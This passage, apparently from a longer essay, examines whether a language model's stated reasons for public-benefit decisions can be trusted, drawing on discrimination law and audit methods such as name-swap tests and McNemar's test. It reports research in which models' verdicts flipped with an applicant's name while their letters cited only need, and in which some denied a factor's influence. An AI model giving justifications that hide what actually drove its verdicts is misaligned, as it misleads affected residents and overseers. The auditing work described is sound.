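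Kolt and colleagues make a related point about government agencies. They note that in American administrative law, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons given for it. In their account, giving reasons makes decisions legitimate, both by helping others to oversee them and by respecting the people affected as rational and autonomous. It also compensates for the public's inability to watch expert officials as they work. They suggest that requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications could help in the same way once direct human oversight is no longer practical. They credit this idea to Hadfield. Hadfield and Gabriel both co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for either of them.

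The comparison with judges leaves out safeguards other than the written opinion. A judge with a financial stake in a case has to step aside, however good her opinion would have been. The parties argue in front of her, usually in public. A city's model has only the safeguards that the city or the developer sets up.

Courts also have a practical reason for not examining a judge's psychology, since nobody can make her decide the same case again with a different name on the file and no memory of the first hearing. An auditor can run this test on a model, for a thousand files if necessary. This justification is therefore weaker for models, although a stated reason remains just as useful for checking facts, binding the city and giving the resident something to contest.

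### Scoring how well a model defends its verdict

If accountability depends on justifications, it would help to measure how good they are. Henselmans and colleagues designed a test of justifications that does not require knowing the right verdict. It uses the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning. Each scheme has a set of critical questions that could defeat the argument. For an argument from expert opinion, one such question is whether the person is really an expert.

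The model under test gives a verdict on a dilemma, with its reasoning and its justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. The model under test answers them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then separately grade each answer, followed by the whole defence, on whether the claims are reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion, and together give adequate grounds for it. A human reviewer settles disagreements about whether a defence has failed.

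An argument from consequences and an argument from rules can both get full marks, because the test checks each one only against the questions for its own scheme. This makes the test suitable for dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

The judges passed most of the defences, failing 18.2 per cent on at least one criterion. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4. About two-thirds of the failures came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose defences failed 54.8 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3, at 50.6 per cent. The other seven models had failure rates between 1.0 and 12.8 per cent. Defences usually failed because they gave insufficient grounds, and few were irrelevant. The two judges agreed on 89.6 per cent of the pass-or-fail decisions. Claude graded some of its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences at about the same rate. Llama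 did poorly partly because it failed to follow the required answer format.

Models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their final justifications, which are what a resident would receive. The difference was only about 0.03 on grounds, and models had both texts available when they defended the reasoning, which may have helped.

Hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" also made up more of the text in defences with weak grounds, at about 1.3 per cent compared with 0.9 per cent in the others. Henselmans and colleagues accept that making concessions can be legitimate when the other person can accept or reject the argument. In a close waiver case, an honest letter might include an admission that another official could have decided differently. That would help the resident decide whether to appeal, but it would probably lower the letter's score.

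The test would also miss the conflict between the two waiver letters. The letter granting the waiver is based on the household's need, so the questions would be about whether the family is short of money and whether helping it is fair to others. The refusal relies more on a rule about savings, so the questions would be about whether the rule applies and whether this household is an exception. A capable model could answer both sets well, and because the judges grade each defence against its own case, both letters could get full marks. The judges do record whether the model keeps to its position, but only within a single exchange.

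An auditor could also ask the model whether it would have decided the same way for someone with a different name. Its answer would presumably be yes, but only a second run with the name changed could check that. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models failed tests of coherence in other work on moral verdicts. They conclude that a model that can defend a verdict can't necessarily keep it stable.

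### Checking a benefits notice against the law

A justification can also be tested against the law it relies on. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system built to do this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme for low-income households. When a county approves, refuses, changes or ends these benefits, it must send the applicant a notice explaining the legal basis for its decision.

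OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, each stored with its section number. It then translated the county's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the system added the facts of the case. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together, checked the combination. If the statements conflict, the solver identifies a small set of rules responsible. A conflict means the explanation doesn't support the decision, though the decision could still be correct.

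One case involved a man in San Diego who lived alone. His monthly income was $2,678.41, made up of $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The income limit in the encoded case was $2,082. The county ended his benefits because his income was over the limit, and the solver found this consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

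They repeated this with 50 cases from state appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The system was right on about 98 per cent of the 100 original and reversed versions, and all its errors were in the student cases. It was worse at identifying the relevant rules. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly identified rules, was 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income.

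These reversed cases were easy to catch, since most readers would see the error in a notice that found an applicant eligible because her income was too high. The test therefore doesn't establish Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's claim that their system finds violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers. A better test would use notices with the wrong income limit or a missing exemption. The same language model encoded both the law and the explanations, so it could misread a rule the same way in both without causing a contradiction.

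Whether such a system would catch a flipped pair depends on how much the law leaves to judgement. An income limit fixes the answer, so if two single people each had $2,678.41 a month and the county approved only one of them, the solver should reject one of the notices without any information about names. The waiver principle does not specify how to weigh lost income against $900 in savings, so both verdicts are consistent with it and the solver would pass both letters. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formal rules cannot fully capture discretionary judgements.

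A programmer could add a rule that covers two cases at once. If F(x) stands for all the facts about application x that are relevant to need, and V(x) for its verdict, the rule would be:

If F(x) = F(y), then V(x) = V(y).

The solver would now report a contradiction if it were given both files from a flipped pair. But two real households almost never have identical circumstances, so the rule would rarely apply unless an auditor created the second file by changing the name in the first. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest later additions to their system could check whether its reasoning is consistent across demographic groups.

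### What a flipped pair would change

People who hold the explanatory version would have to concede that need cannot explain why the two waiver letters differ, since it is the same in both files. They might first ask whether the model sometimes changes its verdict even when the name stays the same, in which case some of the 80 flips are noise. They could still maintain that need usually decides the verdict, but that is less reassuring to the people who were refused. Of the 375 applications refused under name B, the model granted 55 under name A, or about one in seven. A resident cannot tell from her refusal letter whether her application is one of the 55.

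The justificatory version must instead concede that a flipped pair is a problem whether the name or chance made the difference. This follows from Hadfield's account, which says people want to know that a decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors, and was not random". She excludes causal detail only where no rule about decision-making depends on it, and a ban on considering race does depend on it. The city might be able to defend a lottery among close cases if it had announced one, but its letters cite savings. Kolt and colleagues also say the rule of law requires laws to apply equally and without arbitrariness, and warn that models whose outputs vary by chance could make decisions more arbitrary.

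A stricter defender of this view could concede nothing and argue that if the city's principle allows either result, both letters are valid, just as they would be if two conscientious officials had disagreed. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish doing the right thing from responding to the reasons for doing it, and the defender can say that accountability depends only on whether the city did something permissible. This position is consistent, but a city that took it would have to defend treating $900 as disqualifying under one name and harmless under another.

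Gillis and Simons can accept the evidence more easily because they want accountability to focus on whole systems rather than technical explanations to isolated individuals. Under their approach, the city would have to justify using a model that gives opposite verdicts in 8 per cent of pairs, however good each letter is.

The letters would still be useful to the refused resident. If she saw the one written under name A, she could quote its sentence about rent and food and ask why it did not apply to her. But no neighbour received that letter, which exists only because an auditor changed the name on her file. She will not see it unless someone runs the test and shows her the result.

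## The view that stated principles are pretext

A lawyer who handles discrimination claims would be suspicious of the city's two waiver letters. Employers and officials rarely write down that they turned someone away because of race, and most can offer a respectable reason. Over fifty years, American courts have developed rules for when to disbelieve such a reason and what a plaintiff gains by showing that it was false. People who regard the city's stated principle as pretext think these rules fit the waiver case well, because the city cited savings but reached different verdicts on two files with the same savings and different names.

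Most of the rules come from cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A water customer could not sue under it. But courts have applied the same method to housing and contract claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal briefing for the US Congress, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds a city directly.

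### The three steps of *McDonnell Douglas*

Percy Green, a Black mechanic, worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis until the company laid him off in 1964. He protested that its employment practices were racist, and he joined a "stall-in", in which demonstrators stopped their cars on the roads to the plant during the morning rush hour. When the company advertised for mechanics in 1965, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing his part in the protests.

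In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court set out an order of proof for employment discrimination cases. First, the plaintiff makes a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to suggest discrimination if the employer doesn't explain it. Green could do so because he belonged to a racial minority and was qualified for an open job, and the company rejected him but kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. Finally, the plaintiff gets a chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

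A city that uses a language model could easily meet the middle step. The employer has to produce evidence of a lawful reason but does not have to persuade anyone that it is true, as the Court explained in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). The refusal letter citing $900 in savings would probably be enough. Since a model can write a letter like that for any refusal, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the resident can show pretext.

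The Court said the most helpful evidence for Green would be that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had committed comparably serious acts against it. The company could refuse to hire people who disrupted its business, but only if it applied that rule to members of all races. Green was entitled to show that the stated reason was pretext "or discriminatory in its application".

Those last words fit the waiver case better than "pretext." Even if the savings affected the model's verdicts, it counted them against the resident under one name but excused them under the other.

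Statistics about an employer's general practice can also support a claim of pretext, but the Court warned in a footnote that they may not settle why the employer rejected a particular person. The auditor's totals of 55 and 25 are statistics of this kind. A single flipped pair resembles the evidence about white employees, because it compares the city's treatment of two cases.

### What a plaintiff gains by disproving the reason

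A plaintiff can show that the stated reason is false and still lose. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house run by Missouri's prison service, was demoted and then fired in 1984. The trial judge did not believe the employer's reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor punished for his subordinates' violations, his colleagues had gone unpunished for worse conduct, and his boss had provoked the quarrel that led to his dismissal. But the judge ruled against Hicks because he had proved "a crusade to terminate him" without proving that its motive was racial rather than personal.

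In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a factfinder who disbelieves the employer's stated reason may find discrimination but does not have to. The majority read "pretext" to mean pretext for discrimination, so an employer who gives a false reason to hide a personal grudge does not violate Title VII. The dissenters objected that plaintiffs would now have to disprove any innocent reason a court might find in the record, including ones the employer never gave.

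Some lower courts took *Hicks* to mean that plaintiffs always needed further evidence of discrimination, beyond showing that the employer's stated reason was false. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Reeves*. A company had dismissed Roger Reeves, aged 57, for keeping poor attendance records, but he showed that most of the supposed errors came from a faulty time clock. A jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. An appeals court overturned the verdict even though it accepted that the jury could have disbelieved the company. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a prima facie case and good evidence that the stated reason is false can be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

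The Court gave two reasons for this. First, a party's dishonesty about an important fact can be evidence of guilt. Second, once the employer's justification has been rejected, discrimination may be the most likely remaining explanation, since the employer is in the best position to say why it really acted.

Neither ground transfers easily to a letter written by a model. A manager who dismisses someone usually knows why, so a false explanation suggests that he has something to hide. The city's officials do not know what produced the refusal, and a wrong explanation from them may show only that they trusted the model's text. *Hicks* made a similar allowance for companies: one that offers an employee's testimony in good faith is not lying just because the court disbelieves the employee. People disagree about whether pretext requires a motive to hide something. Even if it doesn't, the falsity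 of the letter is weaker evidence of discrimination than it was in Reeves's case, and more depends on the comparison between the two files.

*Hicks* also suggests a defense for the city, which could argue that the second verdict differed only by chance. Chance would then be the nondiscriminatory explanation, as the personal grudge was in the halfway house's case. The argument would be embarrassing, because the city would be conceding that the savings did not settle the matter, but it could succeed against a claim of racial discrimination.

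### Comparisons between jurors

Jury selection has given courts the most practice at comparing cases. Lawyers in American trials can remove a set number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who removes jurors because of their race violates the Constitution, and adopted a three-step test much like the one in Green's case. The defendant points to circumstances that suggest discrimination, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

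Race-neutral reasons are also easy to find in jury selection. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a man from the jury because of his long hair and beard. The Court held that when a prosecutor is first asked for a race-neutral reason, the reason need not be persuasive or even plausible. Defendants therefore look for white jurors whom the prosecutor accepted even though the same reason applied to them.

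In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court found that prosecutors in a Georgia murder trial had used neutral reasons as a pretext for racial discrimination in jury selection. They had removed all four Black people who were eligible for the jury. They said they removed one of them, Marilyn Garrett, partly because she was divorced and, at 34, too young. But they had accepted three of the four divorced white candidates and eight white candidates under 36, and one of the white jurors who served was 21. Foster's lawyers also obtained the prosecutors' notes, in which someone had highlighted the Black candidates' names and marked them with a "B".

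A resident who searched the model's reasoning for something like those notes would probably find nothing, as Karvonen and Marks did when they changed the demographic details on résumés. For such a system, comparing verdicts across demographics may provide the only evidence.

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the same prosecutor had tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders. Over the six trials, the state struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial, it asked the five Black prospective jurors it struck a total of 145 questions, and it asked the eleven white jurors who served a total of 12 questions. The Court pointed out that a prosecutor who questions Black prospective jurors more closely will find more reasons to strike them, and those reasons can then look like real differences between the prospective jurors.

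A model can create differences in a similar way without asking any questions. The model stressed different facts in the two waiver letters, so someone who read only the letters might wrongly conclude that the households were in different situations.

The Court also said in *Flowers* that a defendant does not have to find an identical white juror for a comparison to count. Requiring one would rule out every comparison, because no two jurors are identical.

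### The swapped file as a comparator

Plaintiffs outside jury selection have the same difficulty. An employer can nearly always say that the colleague it treated better had a different supervisor, a longer record or a less serious offence. *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation* came about as close as real cases do to a comparison in which only race differed. A freight company accused three employees of stealing antifreeze from the same shipment, dismissed the two white men and kept the Black man. The company argued that it was free to dismiss people for a serious offence against it, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1976) answered that *McDonnell Douglas* had already ruled out that defence. Even so, the three men could have had different work histories.

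In a swap test, A's file is B's file with another name on it, so the city cannot say that A was more deserving than B. Judges already treat it as a sign of pretext when a neutral reason applies equally to two similar people who were treated differently. The inference ought to be stronger when the two files are identical except for the name. This is the best argument for the pretext view, and it does not depend on any theory of how language models work.

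Under Title VII, a comparator matters mainly as evidence of whether an employer acted because of race. That is a response to an objection a city's lawyer could raise, that nobody was treated better than the resident because A does not exist, whereas the employees whose treatment would have helped Green were real. Housing law offers a partial precedent. Civil rights groups send out pairs of testers, one Black and one white, who pose as similar home-seekers, to see whether a landlord tells them the same thing. Two testers cannot match each other as closely as a swapped file matches the original. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester who had received false information to sue, although she never meant to rent.

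The resident would still need someone to rerun her file on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings, all of which the city controls. Green faced a similar obstacle when the trial court refused his requests for statistical material from the company, before the Supreme Court sent the case back. A resident who cannot get the model rerun is no better off than one refused by a human official.

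### When the name and the savings both mattered

The savings and the name may both have caused the refusal. One of American law's two main ways of dealing with decisions that have more than one cause is the but-for standard, which requires the plaintiff to show that the outcome would have been different without the forbidden factor. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, notes that other factors can have contributed as well, so lawful and unlawful factors can both be but-for causes of the same refusal.

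In 1991, Congress added a more generous standard to Title VII. An employee can establish a violation by showing that race or another protected trait was a motivating factor in the decision, even if there were others. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the violation stands, but the employee cannot recover damages or get the job.

Suppose the city's system scored each application out of 100 and granted the waiver at 60 or above. One resident would score 62 under name A and 58 under name B, and another would score 40 and 36. Name B lowers both scores by four points. It is a but-for cause of refusal only for the first resident, since the second would be refused under either name. If a court accepted that the city had a motive in the legal sense, the name would be a motivating factor in both decisions.

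A swap test that compares verdicts would detect only the first resident. In the auditor's table, she would be one of the 55 people refused under name B alone, while the second resident would be among the 320 refused under both names. To find people like the second resident, an auditor would need a finer measure than the verdict, such as the probability the model assigned to the word "Refused".

The but-for standard is therefore less of an obstacle for the resident with $900 than it sounds. If the flip is not due to chance, she would have received the waiver under the other name, and it does not matter that she would also have received it with lower savings. She may have to meet this standard, because the Supreme Court held in *Comcast* (2020) that claims of race discrimination in contracts require but-for cause.

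A constitutional claim would shift more of the burden to the city. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a zoning case, the Court indicated that once a plaintiff proves that racial purpose was a motivating factor, the government must show that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. The city could hardly show this if its own model had approved the same file under another name. But the resident would first have to prove that someone had a racial purpose, which would be difficult.

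### Rulings since 2025

In many of the experiments described earlier, the people at a disadvantage were White or male. Until recently, five federal appeals circuits would also have required a White man relying on such a result to show "background circumstances" suggesting that his employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority.

The Supreme Court unanimously abolished this requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, claimed that her employer discriminated against her because of her sexual orientation when it gave one job to a lesbian, and when it demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The Court held that Title VII protects individuals and sets the same standard of proof for all of them. It did not decide whether her employer had discriminated.

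This focus on individuals also affects how to read the auditor's table. The city might point out that 25 residents did better under name B, which makes the net difference only 3 percentage points. On the reasoning in *Ames*, the 25 do not cancel out the 55. Each of the 80 people could complain of her own refusal, provided that she could show it was no accident. (Flips in both directions do make chance a more plausible explanation, so the city might have some use for the 25 after all.)

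In March 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a California fire chief who said his city had dismissed him for his Christian faith. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wanted the Court to reconsider the three steps themselves. Thomas (2025) wrote in *Hittle v. City of Stockton* that the Court seemed to have made the framework up "out of whole cloth". The framework was designed to help judges reach a verdict after a trial, but lower courts now use it mostly at summary judgment, where they decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Thomas argued that lower courts often demand too much of plaintiffs at that stage.

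In his separate opinion in *Ames*, Thomas added an objection that also bears on the waiver letters. Under the framework, a plaintiff must prove that the employer's stated reasons were not its true reasons, but under the motivating-factor standard she can win even if the stated reason was one of the true ones. An employee in the waiver resident's position could therefore fail the strict test for pretext, because savings did count against her, and still have a good claim under the statute.

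The McDonnell Douglas framework remains in force for now. Julio Licinio, a former medical school dean in New York, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule it, but the Court refused to hear his case on 12 January 2026. It had not required New York to respond to his petition, according to Sheridan and Myers (2026), writing for the law firm Nelson Mullins in *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. The refusal does not endorse the framework, and Sheridan and Myers think the Court might still take up the question in another case.

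The Eleventh Circuit lets plaintiffs present a "convincing mosaic", a collection of circumstantial evidence from which a jury could infer unlawful intent. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* explains that the mosaic can include ambiguous remarks, better treatment of similar employees and pretextual justifications. In 2024, the same court described employment discrimination law as "a tangle of doctrines, tests, and claim types".

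The Eleventh Circuit tried to clarify some of this in *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025). Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born sheriff's deputy in Georgia, said he had lost his job for reporting race bias. A district court ended his case before trial, but the appeals court revived it in December because the lower court had conflated the pretext test with the mosaic standard. *Piecing Together an Employment Discrimination Claim* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm Venable, notes that an employee can use the mosaic even without a *McDonnell Douglas* prima facie case, and that a plausible explanation from the employer does not end the inquiry.

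A plaintiff who took this route would not have to prove that the reason in the letter was false. She could argue that the flipped pair, the overall split of 55 to 25 and the model's emphasis on different facts under different names together point to discrimination. But the ultimate question is still intent. Seyfarth Shaw's *Ismael v. Roundtree*, another law firm's summary, stresses that the case does not depend on whether a plaintiff can refute the employer's explanation. That helps a plaintiff who cannot refute the letter, but is less helpful to one who has refuted it and has no other evidence.

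Thomas would prefer a rule that sends a claim to trial whenever a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. That rule would allow the same evidence, so the case for treating the city's letters as pretext does not depend on *McDonnell Douglas*.

### The burden of proof in the European Union

In the United States, the burden of persuading the court stays with the plaintiff throughout the case, so if the judge remains unsure what caused a refusal, the plaintiff loses. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, by contrast, a person who believes she has suffered discrimination must establish facts from which a court may presume it. The respondent then has to prove that there was no breach of equal treatment.

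The directive covers public and private bodies, and it extends beyond employment to social protection, social advantages and services available to the public. A hardship waiver for water charges could plausibly come under it. Other directives apply the same rule on proof to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but for most of these grounds only in employment.

The directive does not require A to exist, which answers the objection that A is hypothetical. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation", and the words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparator. Courts normally have to imagine how an employer or landlord would have treated such a person, but a swap test comes close to showing how an AI would.

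A European court need not decide whether the city's letter was a pretext. If the national court found that the flipped pair and the overall figures raised a presumption of discrimination, the city would have to show that ethnic origin played no part. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had placed its meters out of reach, six or seven metres up, in districts where mostly Roma people lived. The EU's Court of Justice held that, once the presumption arose, the company would have to prove that the practice rested only on objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin. A letter that cites a real but partial cause would not meet that standard. Hicks might have won under such a rule, because his employer would have had to prove that the crusade against him was personal.

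This approach puts users of opaque systems at a disadvantage. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's system of individual supplements left staff unable to tell how their pay was calculated, and women earned less on average. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and a woman shows such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. A city that cannot explain its model is in a similar position.

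Residents would still need some facts first, and EU discrimination law does not guarantee access to them. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whether the employer had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that the equality directives gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could consider a complete refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. By the same logic, a court might count a city's refusal to let anyone rerun its model against the city.

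## The view that stated principles are claims to be tested first

In American and European discrimination cases, testing usually starts after somebody complains. Supporters of the third answer think that is too late. They treat "refused for insufficient need" as a claim about how the city's system behaves, and they think the city should check it before relying on it in a letter. Until then, they would not accept the letter as an explanation of the refusal, even if its principle is sensible and the official who signs it is honest.

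### Two predictions

If a refusal is based on insufficient need, the verdict should stay the same when only the name changes (the name prediction) and should change when the household's need changes enough (the need prediction).

Testing only the name prediction or only the need prediction is not enough. A system that refuses everyone passes the name prediction, but its letters about need are false, because it would also refuse a household with no income and no savings. The city's model could pass a test of the need prediction and still use the name, by granting the waiver to everyone with less than $100 in savings, refusing everyone with more than $2,000, and deciding the cases in between by name. An auditor who edited only the savings would see verdicts change much as the letters imply and would miss the effect of the name.

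In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the same two demands of hiring systems, using terms from psychological testing. A system has criterion validity if relevant qualifications affect its choices, and discriminant validity if irrelevant characteristics do not. To avoid arguments about who deserves a job, they built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met every requirement, then a better version with extra preferred qualifications and a worse one with some requirements missing. To test discriminant validity, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two copies different signals of race and gender, so a valid screener should abstain from choosing between them.

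Castleman and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 96 per cent of the unequal pairs, but many models did worse, and models did not reliably decline to choose between equals. They warn that a high score is necessary but not sufficient, since one real applicant rarely has everything another has and more. The same method would work for waivers. If two households have identical files except that one has less in savings, that household is needier on any reasonable reading, so testers don't first have to settle how savings weigh against lost income.

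*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023), a philosophical article mostly about credit scoring, treats similar checks as evidence of fairness. The negative evidence is that changing an irrelevant attribute would not have altered the verdict. The positive evidence is that the applicant could have got a better verdict by changing something within her control. This positive evidence is stronger when the change is easier, so it is stronger if she needed to pay off $2,000 of debt than if she needed to pay off $5,000 and change careers.

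That emphasis on control suits loans better than hardship waivers. The resident did not choose to have her hours cut, and need is a ground for relief partly because people often cannot help being in need. An auditor of waivers should use the broader standard the article also mentions, which is whether a feature is relevant to the purpose of the decision.

### Running the tests

The auditor begins by running identical files more than once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get different verdicts on different runs. If 50 of the 1,000 files flipped on a plain rerun, the city could fairly attribute many of the 80 flips in the table to that instability. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response to each version of a file, which is enough to detect a tendency to favour one group across thousands of files but not to show how unstable any single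 verdict was.

The next test, the name swap, needs controls. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied models that judge which of two summaries is better. They kept the summaries the same and, in different runs, removed the labels showing which kind of software had written each one, reversed them, or attached a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The waiver auditor could likewise run files with no name, and files in which only the application number had changed. If a new number flipped as many verdicts as a new name, there would be less reason to think the name caused the flips.

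The auditor then edits the factor cited in the refusal letter, which is the household's savings of $900 against a debt of $640. She lowers the savings to $600, $300 and zero and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If the model still refuses the household when it has no savings, the savings did not decide the case. If the model approves the household only when savings fall below $100, the savings mattered, but the letter's comparison with the $640 debt would be misleading.

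Running this series under both names would also measure the name's effect in dollars. Suppose the model granted the waiver to this household with savings of up to $1,000 under name A, but only up to $640 under name B. Changing the name from A to B would lower the savings limit by $360, a figure that a court or a city council could grasp more easily than a test statistic. The refusal letter would correctly state the rule that the model applied under name B, even though the model applied a different rule under name A.

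It would take less work to ask the model what would have changed its verdict. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports a test of this approach on seven open-weight models. In one example, a model correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. When told to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed one of the weights, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when it solved the revised problem. On that set of maths problems, most models' revisions produced the intended answer less than 10 per cent of the time. The models did better on most other tasks, though often poorly when predicting income from census records. Answers could also change when the earlier exchange was still in the model's input, so an auditor should run every edited file in a new conversation.

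Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used consistency checks to test models' explanations of their own answers and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. A city therefore cannot rely on test results from another city's tax office, and it should repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model.

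After the runs, the auditor reads both letters in every flipped pair. She looks for any mention of the name or ethnicity, and for facts that the model treated differently in the two versions. In one of the loan pairs from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 treated a janitor's stated income of $156,564 as a possible sign of fraud when the file described him as Caucasian, and as a strength when it described him as African American. The auditor should also read the pairs whose verdicts match, because the model may refuse a resident under both names but on different grounds. Tapwal and colleagues measured this by scoring how much an explanation's wording changed when the verdict stayed the same, and counting the cases above a threshold set in advance.

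The last step is to compare all the results with thresholds the auditor wrote down before the first run. Otherwise the city could choose a standard it meets after seeing the results. For the need prediction, the city might commit to a threshold under which at least 95 per cent of refusals that cite savings become waivers when those savings are set to zero and no other ground for refusal remains.

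The computing for the waiver audit is cheap. Three runs of 1,000 files, with two names and five levels of savings, produce 30,000 responses. Arcuschin and colleagues paid about $3,500 for 2.3 million responses to edited files, using both cheap and expensive models. At that average rate, the audit would cost about $46. The staff time to read 160 letters from 80 flipped pairs would cost more than that.

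A wider search for factors that nobody suspects costs more. The whole project by Arcuschin and colleagues cost $5,043, or about $97 for each unstated influence it found. They estimate that testing 100 possible factors on 1,000 new files would cost $80 to $200 to prepare, plus $10 to $350 for each model. The search covers only factors that a person or a model proposes. A waiver system that passed a test for names might still respond to the applicant's neighbourhood, so the city should publish the list of factors it tested along with the result.

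### McNemar's test on the waiver table

The 55 and 25 flipped pairs in the waiver table are the raw material for McNemar's test, a method from 1947 for comparing paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 920 pairs that agree, since they give no evidence about which name does better. If the name made no difference, each flipped pair would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin, and the 80 pairs would split roughly 40 to 40. The test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

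(55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 900 / 80 = 11.25

If only chance were at work, this figure would exceed 3.84 in just 5 per cent of tests and reach 11.25 in fewer than one in a thousand. The city's system therefore fails the name prediction at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The gap in grant rates is 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 4.7.

Whether a result is significant also depends on how many cues the auditor tests. An auditor who tries 100 cues should expect about five to cross the 5 per cent threshold by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of cues they test. With 100 cues, the test statistic must exceed about 12.1 instead of 3.84, so the waiver result of 11.25 would no longer count as significant. An auditor who chose this one comparison in advance can use 3.84, but one who found it while searching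 through 100 cues should repeat the test on fresh files before accusing anyone.

McNemar's test can also miss an influence because it detects only whether the flips favor one group. If the 80 flipped pairs had split 40 to 40, the result would have been zero. The flips might then be noise, or the name might help some applicants and hurt others depending on the rest of the file. The reruns of unchanged files from the start of the audit would help distinguish these possibilities. If those reruns flipped only 10 verdicts and changing the name flipped 80, the name mattered even though neither group came out ahead.

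A result below the threshold also doesn't show that the name has no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that the test would detect four times out of five, assuming that a fifth of all pairs flip. At the 5 per cent level, that gap is 8.9 points with 200 files, 4.4 with 800 and 3.1 with 1,600. A city that wanted to pass could therefore test very few files. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within, say, one point of zero, which will rarely happen with a small sample.

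### When an influence counts as unstated

For Arcuschin and colleagues, a cue is an unstated influence if it passes McNemar's test and the model cites it in no more than 30 per cent of flipped pairs. A flipped pair counts towards that limit if either response cites the cue as a justification, so with 80 flipped pairs, up to 24 can include a letter that cites the name. The limit is above zero because the language model that checks for citations makes mistakes. Arcuschin and colleagues report that changing the limit makes little difference, since models tend to cite a factor either very often or hardly at all.

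A disclaimer counts as a citation, so even a false one can take an influence off the list. Suppose that in 25 of the 80 pairs, one of the letters contained the sentence "The applicant's religion was not a factor in this decision." That is 31 per cent, so religion would no longer count as an unstated influence, even though it had changed the verdicts and the model had denied that it had.

This is defensible for Arcuschin and colleagues' purpose, which was to find influences that someone monitoring a model's reasoning would miss. A monitor who reads that religion was "not a factor" at least knows to look into religion. But the same sentence would probably reassure a refused resident. An auditor of letters should sort them into those that cite the name as a reason, those that do not mention it and those that deny its influence. If the name changed the verdicts, she should treat denying its influence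 as at least as serious as not mentioning the name.

### Comparing causes with citations

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting a factor as cited only if the explanation implies that it had an effect. An explanation that denies the factor had an effect therefore does not count as citing it.

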